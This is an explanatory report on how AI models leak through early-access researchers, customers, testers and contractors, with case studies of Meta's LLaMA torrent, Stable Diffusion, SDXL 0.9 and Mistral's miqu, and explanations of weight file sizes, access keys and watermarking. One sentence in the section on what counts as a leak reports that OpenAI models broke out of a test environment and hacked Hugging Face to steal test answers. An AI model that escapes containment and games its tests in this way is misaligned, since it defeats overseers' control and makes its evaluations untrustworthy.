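# How AI models leak through researchers, customers, testers and contractors before release

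## What outsiders receive when they get a model early

AI developers often give chosen outsiders early access to a new model, letting them use it or hold a copy before the public can. These outsiders include researchers, safety testers, artists, paying customers and contractors. A model leaks when it, or the ability to use it, spreads to people the developer did not approve. Early access has led to several leaks, from the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

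How much a developer can do about a leak depends mostly on what the outsider received. Some outsiders receive a file that contains the model, while others can only send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

### Weights, and why nobody can call back a copy

A model turns an input, such as a question or the description of a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes them as numerical values that a model learns during training. In training, the developer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights to improve its output. A fairly short program sets out the order of the arithmetic, and for common designs that program is public. Someone who has the weights therefore has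 nearly everything needed to run the model.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks by an international group of experts. Copying the result costs almost nothing, because it is just a file, and not always a very big one:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the learned numbers, so for this sum it is the same thing as a weight. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the common precision of 16 bits:

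70,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140,000,000,000 bytes, or 140 GB

The same model at 4 bits:

70,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35,000,000,000 bytes, or 35 GB

Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same two figures for one of Meta's language models. Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the weights are rounded coarsely. This makes the model slightly less accurate, and Harvard Edge puts the loss at roughly 2 to 5%. Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, the page for an 8-bit version of a similar model, gives a memory saving of about half.

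A one-terabyte disk, an ordinary size for a home computer, can hold seven copies of the 140 GB file or 28 of the smaller one. The smaller file takes about 47 minutes to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Even a model with a trillion parameters would fit on the disk, since it would take up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Running the model is harder than storing it because the weights have to sit in fast memory, usually on a graphics card. SitePoint, a site for web developers, estimates the memory needed as the same product of parameters and bits, plus an allowance for the text the model is working on. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 GB, so the 16-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two, while the 4-bit version fits on one. Image generators can be far smaller. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from August 2022,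 said Stable Diffusion needed under 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card.

Once someone else has the model file, the developer can't shut that copy off, because it runs without any connection to the company. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights that may show whose copy leaked, but this doesn't reverse the leak. NTIA points out that deleting the file from a website has limited effect, because people who have already downloaded it can share it by other means. One such means is a torrent, in which everyone who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The French developer Mistral AI chose to publish its Mixtral 8x7B model that way in 2023.

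The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents takedowns as somewhat more effective, describing removal from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual users. A motivated person can still find a copy, and can remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further on the kinds of request it refuses. The developer cannot see this happen or send out a fix.

### Gated downloads and research licences

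Developers commonly share weights with a chosen group through gated downloads, where approved applicants each download a full copy. Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, offers this to anyone who posts a model there. According to its *Gated models* documentation, applicants must share their username and email address with the model's authors, who can ask for more information. Approval goes to individuals, never to a whole organisation. The documentation lists sharing early research models before a wider release as a common use.

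Meta's *Hugging Face* page explains how to get its Llama models. The applicant picks a model, fills in a form and accepts a licence. Meta then reviews the details, which can take a few days, and emails the applicant when it approves the request.

After that, the developer's control over the copy is mainly legal. A research licence is a contract that lets the recipient study the model and typically forbids using it commercially or passing on the weights. NTIA notes that restrictions like these can be hard to enforce. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients, because each has the whole model and any one of them could leak it through carelessness or defiance. Suppose 1,000 people get copies and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing theirs on. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

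### Hosted access, keys and revocation

With hosted access, the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the user never holds the weights. The user may type into a website or an app, or use software that sends requests to an endpoint, which is the hosted model's address.

An endpoint usually recognizes approved requests by an access key, a secret string that the user's software attaches to each request. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* calls it "a unique code that identifies your requests". The key identifies an account but can't show who is using it. OpenAI warns customers that if a key leaks, strangers can use the service through the holder's account. Its terms forbid sharing keys, and it advises customers to give each team member a separate one with an expiry date.

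Separate keys matter for revocation, which means cancelling a key or account. If ten people share one key, the developer cannot cut off the person who leaked it without cutting off the other nine.

A developer can also take the whole model offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in June 2026. A US government directive had barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both within days of unveiling them. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 go back to a small group of users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still carries a notice that the model was unavailable and a later one that a set of US organisations had it again. Neither model had leaked, but the episode shows that a developer can completely withdraw a hosted model, whereas Meta could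 not withdraw a Llama file already on someone else's disk.

Revoking access stops misuse only once somebody has noticed it, and cancelling a key does not retrieve the text, pictures or software flaws that its holder has already obtained from the model. Using a model can also give outsiders some of what they would get by holding a copy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which outsiders worked out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. It warns that outsiders with deeper access might recover some of the weights.

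The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download. At the first four levels, the developer keeps the weights. The scale has no separate level for weights shared with a chosen few, although NTIA mentions this arrangement, giving vetted researchers as an example. A developer that shares weights this way intends to keep the model restricted but can no longer take it back.

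### Who gets early access, and why

Academic researchers mostly want the weights, because they study what happens inside a model, retrain it and check other people's results. Few universities could afford to train a large model themselves. In return, the developer gets free scrutiny and some goodwill. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers first, while it prepared a public release, and Hugging Face hosted the weights for those who were approved.

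Safety testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, while the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. Charnock and colleagues sort the access testers may receive into three levels. Black-box access lets them send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access opens up the internals fully. Deeper access allows better tests but also makes a leak more harmful. Testers may also get a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. If that version leaked, it would be more dangerous than the one eventually released to the public.

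Charnock and colleagues think leaks by testers are unlikely, and that developers can reduce the risk. Even white-box testing can run through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Testers usually have little time with a model. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A longer testing window gives better results but also means a leaked access key can be used for longer.

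Governments are becoming early users too. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a voluntary scheme under which US agencies could have the most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" do. Officials would also help choose those partners. The order calls for protections against insiders as well as outside attackers. The details of those protections are hard to judge because the White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

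Artists and other trial users show a developer what people will do with a model, and they generate good publicity. Stability AI counted more than 10,000 testers of Stable Diffusion, who were making 1.7 million images a day. OpenAI invited a smaller group of artists to try its video generator, Sora.

Paying customers want early access to models, and sometimes there is a public reason to give it to them. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. All access was hosted, through Anthropic's own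 service and three cloud providers. One of the providers, Amazon, limited access to an "allow-list" of organisations, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations, and presumably many more people had working logins. Other customers need the weights because they want to run a model on their own machines. Mistral has supplied customers in this way.

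Contractors get early access because the developer hires them to write training examples, grade the model's answers or test it. They often work in a vendor environment, a computer system that the developer sets aside for such work. The developer may have approved the contracting firm without knowing much about each person who logs in.

### What counts as a leak

A leak can spread a copy of the model's weights or only access to a hosted model. Either way, it starts with someone who had legitimate access. That person may share it deliberately, as a protest or a favour, or accidentally, for instance by leaving an access key in public code.

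Theft by intrusion differs from a leak in that the attacker breaks in without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the 2022 break-in at NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and pictures, unless the statement covers only large general-purpose models, the report's main subject. Theft and leaks can also be hard to tell apart. Someone who gets in with a contractor's login, for example, uses real permission that belongs to another person.

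An accidental announcement is less serious, because a draft blog post or a stray menu entry may reveal that a model is coming but doesn't give anyone the model. A leak is a failure to control who has a model, so it doesn't include an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, which is a failure to contain what the model does. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a breakout of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI models got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal test answers.

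The first cases below involve weights that went to researchers (Meta's LLaMA and Stable Diffusion) and to a customer (Mistral's miqu), with the NovelAI theft included for contrast. The next involve access keys for Sora and for models at Elon Musk's company xAI. The last involves a contractor's systems, through which outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview. The aim in each case is to identify the step at which approved access became unapproved.

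## Weights sent to researchers: LLaMA and Stable Diffusion

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, anyone could download them. Stable Diffusion had leaked during a similar researcher release six months earlier, but the LLaMA leak is much better documented, partly because one of the people who spread the model wrote down what he did.

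### Why Meta limited LLaMA to researchers

Meta had released language models openly before LLaMA, and the most recent release had gone badly. In November 2022 its research laboratory, FAIR, publicly released Galactica, a chatbot for scientific questions, along with its weights. Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that Galactica cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. When people asked why LLaMA was harder to get, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that last time critics "threw vitriol at our face".

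Some people at Meta also wanted limits. The company's researchers in Paris had hoped to release the model, then called Genesis, openly. The New York Times (2023) reported that the legal and policy teams objected and reminded the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of Facebook's years of trouble over hate speech and misinformation. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could attract regulators. Giving the weights only to researchers looks like a compromise.

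Outsiders had good reason to want the model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four versions with between 6.7 and 65.2 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most of the tests in the paper, and it could run on a single graphics card. The largest version was competitive with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google did not let anyone download GPT-3 or PaLM.

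### How approved researchers got the weights

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would decide on access case by case. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply. The licence allowed only noncommercial research.

According to *LLaMA*, the instructions that Meta published with the code, an applicant first filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed URL, which is a web address with a code built into it. The applicant pasted the address into a short script that downloaded the files. Like an access key, the link worked for anyone who had it, but it let them download the weights themselves.

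It is not clear how carefully Meta checked applicants. The New York Times reported that the company released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. If 4,000 was the final total, fewer than one applicant in 25 got in, which sounds strict. But The Decoder reported at the time, in *Meta's LLaMA leak*, that numerous Reddit users said Meta gave them access without much questioning. Both could be true if Meta checked each applicant only quickly and had a long backlog.

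The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on the weights. The probability of at least one leak would be about 63% with 1,000 recipients and 98% with 4,000 (1 − 0.999^4000). To keep that probability below 5% with 4,000 recipients, each would need to have less than about a one-in-78,000 chance of leaking, and no application form can select people that reliably. The actual number of recipients at the time of the leak may have been lower, since Meta had been handing out links for only a week.

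### The torrent and the pull request

On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, and places it in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Time zones can't explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India is still Thursday in America. Either way, the leak came about a week after the announcement.

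Somebody then advertised the torrent on Meta's own page for the LLaMA code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Outsiders can propose a change to a GitHub project by submitting a "pull request". This pull request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's instructions. Analytics India Magazine reported that it also included the link to Meta's application form, apparently to make fun of the application process. A second pull request offered another set of weights. Visitors could see both proposals even if Meta didn't accept them, because pull requests to a public project are public as soon as someone submits them.

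### The leaker's own link

Meta's servers were far faster than the torrent, so the joke about bandwidth was wrong. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes online as shawwn, discovered this by accident. He told a reporter from The Verge about it on 6 March and later posted the whole exchange.

Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's personal link. He used the link to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model. He then explained on Twitter how to do the same.

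Meta shut off the link within about two hours. Presser at first accepted this, but then remembered that the internet company Cloudflare has a storage service that does not charge for downloads. Most hosts charge for each gigabyte they send, so sharing a popular model of this size could cost thousands of dollars. He copied the files to Cloudflare in 90 minutes and changed his script to fetch them from there. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement in the next few days, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the model, although he had no count.

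Meta responded fairly quickly, cancelling the link after two hours. This stopped its own servers from supplying strangers but did not affect the copies people had already made. Presser argued that his own part mattered little because "determined hackers" could use the torrent anyway. They could, but he had also made the download quick and simple for everyone else.

His notes make it possible to check what leaked. According to the notes, which he published with the script as shawwn, the download came to 235,164,838,073 bytes. The parameter counts that Touvron and colleagues gave for the four versions add up as follows:

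6.7 + 13.0 + 32.5 + 65.2 = 117.4 billion parameters

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

117,400,000,000 × 2 = 234,800,000,000 bytes, or 234.8 GB

The recorded size is about 0.2% larger, which rounding in the published counts and a few small accompanying files would explain. The leak therefore contained the full set of models, without quantisation to shrink them. The files were also genuine. A torrent program compares each piece of a file with a fingerprint stored in the torrent, and when Presser gave his program the files he had downloaded from Meta, they matched at once.

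Copying 235 GB at 220 megabytes a second takes about 18 minutes. Training the largest version alone had taken Meta about 21 days on 2,048 data-centre chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. That much computing would cost about $2 million at the rental price Presser mentioned, about $2 per chip-hour, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

Many people who tried the leaked model were disappointed at first. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which control how the program picks each next word. The code had no penalty for repetition, for example, so the model kept repeating itself. After he changed the settings, he thought it came close to GPT-3. Other people quickly reduced the hardware it needed. One reader of the technology forum Hacker News reported running the largest version on a single 80 GB chip, at 8 bits per weight, for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported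 that others had run the smallest version on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a card made for video games.

### Whether Meta could identify the leaker

The reporter had seen speculation that a Meta employee was responsible. Presser did not think so, because the link in the torrent looked like one Meta had sent to an approved applicant. He thought Meta could identify the applicant, since it probably generated a separate link for each person and kept a list that someone could check. He said he would be "shocked" if nobody checked it.

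This was a reasonable guess from outside. Analytics India Magazine went further and wrote that the leaker had left in a unique identifier meant specifically to catch leakers, but gave no source. A separate link for each applicant would make tracing possible whether or not Meta had intended that.

A match would have led Meta to an application but might not have identified the leaker. The applicant could have used a false name or forwarded the email to a friend who then posted the files. The clue also existed only because the leaker carelessly shared the folder without deleting the script, which contained the link.

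Whether Meta ever made the comparison is unclear. The statement it gave to reporters that week did not mention an investigation or a suspect.

### Meta's statement and the first reactions

Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes at length the statement in which a spokesperson said the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had shared earlier models, and conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". By then the attempt had succeeded, but the spokesperson still thought the release strategy struck the right balance between responsibility and openness. The company sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights but said it would not give up open research, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later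 told Goldman that the attempt to restrict the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a better balance but was now "in the worst place of all". The model was still relatively closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. The application process now mainly hindered people who followed it, such as students waiting for approval, while a spammer could download the model by torrent.

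Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more worried about undiscovered abilities. Developers did not fully understand what such models could do, so each new copy raised the chance that someone would find a dangerous ability. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted large amounts of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

There is little evidence of actual harm in the first few months, and some of the best-known examples did not come from the leak. Researchers at Stanford University, who had the weights with Meta's permission according to VentureBeat, used LLaMA to build a chatbot called Alpaca. According to a New York Times article reprinted by The New Zealand Herald, one of them got it to explain how to dispose of a body without being caught, and told colleagues that releasing it would be like "a grenade available to everyone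 in a grocery store". Stanford took the chatbot offline. Alpaca would have existed without the leak, but it is evidence of what people could do with LLaMA, including those who got the leaked weights.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In the letter, which is on the U.S. Senate (2023) website, they asked nine groups of questions and gave Meta until 15 June to answer. Several of them concerned the way LLaMA had reached researchers:

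- How many researchers did Meta approve, and how did it select and vet them?
- Did it assess, before the release, how likely the model was to reach anyone else?
- What technical and administrative safeguards did it use to prevent that?
- Did it consider giving researchers hosted access through an API, or letting them run LLaMA in a restricted environment on Meta's side?
- When does it think researchers need the full model, despite the risk that it will get out?

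The senators accepted that open models can help outsiders find and fix flaws and can keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, given its weak protection. Hawley's office, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), called the vetting and safeguards apparently "minimal". The senators also pointed out that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

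That comparison was a little unfair. ChatGPT is a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests, whereas LLaMA was a research model that continued whatever text it received, which Presser compared to autocomplete. Still, for someone worried about fraud, the lack of refusals made the leak worse.

Several experts told VentureBeat that the senators had overreacted. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the leading companies' models and did not pose an unacceptable risk. He also noted that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since released a better model openly, so LLaMA's release had made little difference to how far such models spread. This argument is stronger for June than for March, when CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public.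 On Manning's account, the leak gave the public a model of LLaMA's ability about three months early.

Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, said that spammers had much cheaper methods than language models. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, saw the letter as an attempt to intimidate developers of open models without passing a law. None of these objections dealt with the senators' more specific questions, such as how Meta had chosen the people who received LLaMA, which even someone who thought the model was harmless might ask.

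Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff that week that Meta remained committed to open research. Neither Meta's vetting criteria nor any reply it sent to the senators seems to be public. The closest available figure for the number of researchers is the 4,000 that The New York Times reported six months later.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta did not respond to the leak by restricting access further. About a week after the letter, VentureBeat passed on a report that the company was preparing a version for commercial use. Zuckerberg had said in a podcast interview that people were widely respecting LLaMA's research licence, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. The ban on commercial use was separate from the ban on sharing the weights, so people could respect the first despite the leak. A company that sold a product based on LLaMA would have been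 easy to find and sue. Presser had warned his readers that Facebook's lawyers would pursue anyone who started charging money.

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with its weights, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). The licence still had some restrictions, such as a limit on use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Goldman describes as a way to deter Meta's biggest competitors.

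The leak may have helped lead Meta to an open release. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, asking Meta to open the model fully, and the leaders began holding weekly calls about what to do. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, or who would be liable if somebody used it for hacking. Zuckerberg heard the arguments and decided in favour of releasing it openly.

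But Meta might well have chosen open release without the leak. LeCun had argued for openness since he joined the company in 2013, and the Paris researchers had originally wanted to release LLaMA openly. Meta had also received more than 100,000 applications for access, which showed the demand. LeCun was on the winning side of the argument and was looking back after Llama had become a success, so his account may overstate the role of public enthusiasm. The leak probably did weaken the case for caution, because the lawyers had warned about what would happen if strangers got Meta's weights, and strangers now had them.

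### Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Weights that a developer plans to publish can still leak before the release date. This happened twice to Stability AI, which gave researchers access for a short period before an open release.

Stability AI opened Stable Diffusion to researchers in August 2022 and promised a public release "soon". The model then reportedly leaked on 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates this to 17 August. Stability AI released the weights publicly later that month.

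The evidence for the Stable Diffusion leak is much weaker than for LLaMA. The database entry relies on one TechCrunch report and does not explain how the file reached 4chan. An approved researcher may have posted it, but many other people could have had a copy. LMU Munich, Runway and Stability AI developed the model with help from the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, and Hugging Face was hosting the files.

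It is also hard to say how much harm the early leak caused. The people in the fake pictures were harmed, and they might have been spared for a few days if access had stayed limited to researchers. But the public release soon let anyone make such pictures, and in their 2023 letter, the senators blamed the open launch, not the leak, for violent and sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had already accepted most of the risk when it decided to publish the model. The August leak cut short the time it had set aside for researchers to examine the model first.

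### SDXL 0.9 in the summer of 2023

Ten months later Stability AI used almost the same arrangement for a larger image generator, SDXL 0.9. It asked researchers to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and apply for access to the model's two parts, a base model that makes a picture and a refiner that adds detail. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. Stability AI said the restricted period would let it collect feedback and improve the model, and that it aimed to release version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

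An academic email address is a weak test of whether someone will keep a file private, because universities give them to students as well as professors. Hobbyists also had a strong reason to want the SDXL 0.9 weights, because the model could run on a gaming card with 8 GB of memory, while the largest LLaMA model was too big for almost any home computer.

In early July, about two weeks after the announcement, a 91.3 GB torrent of the model appeared. This is far more than the model needed. Stability AI gave the combined size of the two parts as 6.6 billion parameters, and even at 32 bits, or four bytes, per parameter that comes to:

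6,600,000,000 × 4 = 26,400,000,000 bytes, or 26.4 GB

The torrent was more than three times as big, so it probably held the same weights in several file formats. Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, a little later than planned. By then, the unfinished version had been available through the torrent for about three weeks.

The public could already make pictures with SDXL 0.9 through Clipdrop, Stability AI's website, and the company had planned to add it to other hosted services from 26 June. The leak let people run the model on their own computers and train it further. Stability AI may have lost some paying customers for a few weeks, but the open release would soon have given the same people a free alternative.

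Further training caused a less obvious problem. Many people who use Stable Diffusion models train add-ons for them, often to produce a particular character or style. An add-on can be a small file of changes to the model's weights. Training chooses those changes so that, added to one particular set of weights, they give the desired result:

weights of version 0.9 + changes = model that draws in the chosen style

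Version 1.0 had different weights, so adding the same changes to it gives a combination that nobody trained, and the style could come out weak or distorted. People who built add-ons on the leaked version risked having to remake them three weeks later. Stability AI probably faced confusion about which add-on worked with which version, and early opinions about a model it had not finished. Someone with the torrent was more likely to complain publicly about a fault in version 0.9 than an approved researcher, who could report it under the feedback scheme.

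The short wait may have made a leak more likely. Someone who shares a file that will be free in three weeks can tell themselves they are doing no real harm, and the developer has little to gain from suing over it. The short wait may also explain why Stability AI was willing to rely on such light restrictions on access again after losing control of Stable Diffusion the year before.

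## Weights given to a customer: Mistral's miqu model and the use of watermarks

In January 2024, a language model that Mistral AI had supplied to a few business customers appeared on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Mistral presumably knew these customers better than Meta knew the thousands of researchers who received LLaMA. It had also watermarked the leaked copy, and the watermark could in principle show who had leaked it.

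### The upload and the clues

VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b on or about 28 January. The same day somebody, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan. miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* offered three files, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. For a model with 70 billion parameters, those sizes work out at about 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits per weight, so all three versions were quantised.

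Several clues pointed to Mistral. The description of miqu told users to follow Mistral's prompt format. Developers train a chat model on instructions set between particular markers, and the model works best when users supply the same ones. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it had published Mixtral 8x7B as a torrent with little explanation a few weeks earlier. Others blamed an employee or a customer.

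These clues were weak because anyone can train a model to use Mistral's format and give it a suggestive name. People took the upload seriously mainly because the model performed so well.

### The scores users reported

Users tested miqu within days. The newsletter issue *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* reported that it scored 84.5 on EQ-Bench and 74 on MMLU. EQ-Bench tests how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most of the early tests. In some it beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, and on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

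Another user converted the weights back to a 16-bit format. This made the model easier to train further, though it couldn't restore the detail that quantisation had removed, and other people soon built on it. The converted copy, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, scored 73.04 on a test of school science questions and 88.61 on one that asks for the most sensible ending to a passage.

TechBriefly (2024), however, described tests in which miqu did worse than the version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions. Hobbyists ran most of these tests, with different settings and different versions of the file, so small differences in score mean little. Still, the scores suggest that miqu was roughly as good as the models Mistral was offering at the time.

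### Mensch's explanation

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Slashdot carried the news on 31 January, three days after the upload.

According to Mensch, Mistral wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers, so it retrained a model from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. This meant training Llama 2's published weights further, which is much faster than starting from random numbers. The main stage of training finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, and about four months before the leak.

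In the statement VentureBeat quoted, Mensch did not say that the model was a version of Mistral Medium. The newsletter's title presents the link to Mistral Medium as confirmed, but it seems to be an inference from the model's age and ability.

### Why Mistral gave customers the weights

Mistral may not have been able to offer hosted access in time. The company was still working on a hosted service the day the retraining finished, according to *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (Mistral AI, 2023), published that same day. It could send a customer a file straight away, whereas a hosted service needs servers, accounts, billing and staff.

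Mistral's business plan also included giving customers its weights. The company had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, without a product (Smith and Lewin, 2023, *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*). In the memo it showed investors, later reposted as *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), it criticised OpenAI for making businesses send their private data to a secret model in a public cloud. Mistral promised that its own customers would always have access to the trained weights, even of models it didn't publish.

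Mensch made a similar case in a 2024 McKinsey interview, *Creating a European AI unicorn*. He said many European companies did not use public clouds, often for good reasons. By licensing the weights, Mistral let them run a model on their own machines and modify it as they liked. A bank could connect such a model to its customer records without sending those records to anyone else.

This arrangement protects the customer's data, but the developer gives up control of its model. The customer also determines how many people can copy the file. Mistral's memo proposed giving its best unpublished model to integrators, firms that install and adapt software for other companies. If an integrator has 20 engineers on a project and its client has ten more, approving that one customer gives 30 people the chance to leak the weights. Nobody has said publicly whether an integrator was involved in the miqu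 leak, but the general problem is the same in Mensch's explanation, which was that an employee of a company Mistral had approved passed on the file.

### A mild reaction

Mensch submitted an edit to the model's description on Hugging Face titled "Might consider attribution", a joke about the uploader's failure to credit Mistral. He did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and its three files were still on the site about a year later, under the original miqudev account.

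Users noticed how relaxed he was. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person asked Hugging Face to take the model down out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open AI. Another replied that "mistral seems to not care", and a third promised to upload the files again if they disappeared.

Mistral had several reasons to be relaxed about the leak. The model was old, and Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly". He also used the leak to advertise, saying that Mistral had made good progress since and telling readers to "stay tuned". A lawsuit would have seemed inconsistent with the company's promotion of open models, and might have worried other customers.

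Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, and there seems to be no public record of legal action against either. Mistral could have ended the contract or settled the matter privately.

### How a watermark identifies a recipient

The person who leaked LLaMA accidentally left a personal download link in the torrent and could have deleted it. A watermark in the weights is harder to remove because it is part of the model. Before sending out a copy, the developer makes small changes to the weights that form a code, and records which recipient got that code. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the code from the file and looks up who received it.

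One simple way to write a bit is to secretly pick 10,000 weights and raise each by 0.0001 for a 1 or lower it by the same amount for a 0. To read the bit, the developer subtracts its private record of those weights' original values from their values in the leaked file and averages the differences. A positive average means 1 and a negative average means 0.

This can work even if quantisation changes each weight by much more than 0.0001. Suppose that rounding adds an error of typically 0.001, ten times the size of the mark, and that the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Most of them cancel in the average:

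typical error in the average = 0.001 ÷ √10,000 = 0.00001

The mark is now ten times as large as the error. Writing eight bits this way would use 80,000 weights, about one in every million in a model the size of miqu.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible codes, so eight bits can distinguish 2^8 = 256 recipients. Suppose customer 178 gets the number 178 in binary, and one bit flips before the developer reads the leaked file:

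customer 178's code: 10110010
code in the leaked file: 10110011

The second code is 179, so the developer would accuse the wrong customer. If each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, the developer reads all eight correctly 66% of the time (0.95^8).

Error correction reduces this risk by adding spare bits. The simplest method writes every bit three times and takes a majority vote when reading:

code as written: 111 000 111 111 000 000 111 000
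code as read: 111 010 111 110 000 000 111 001
after the vote: 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0

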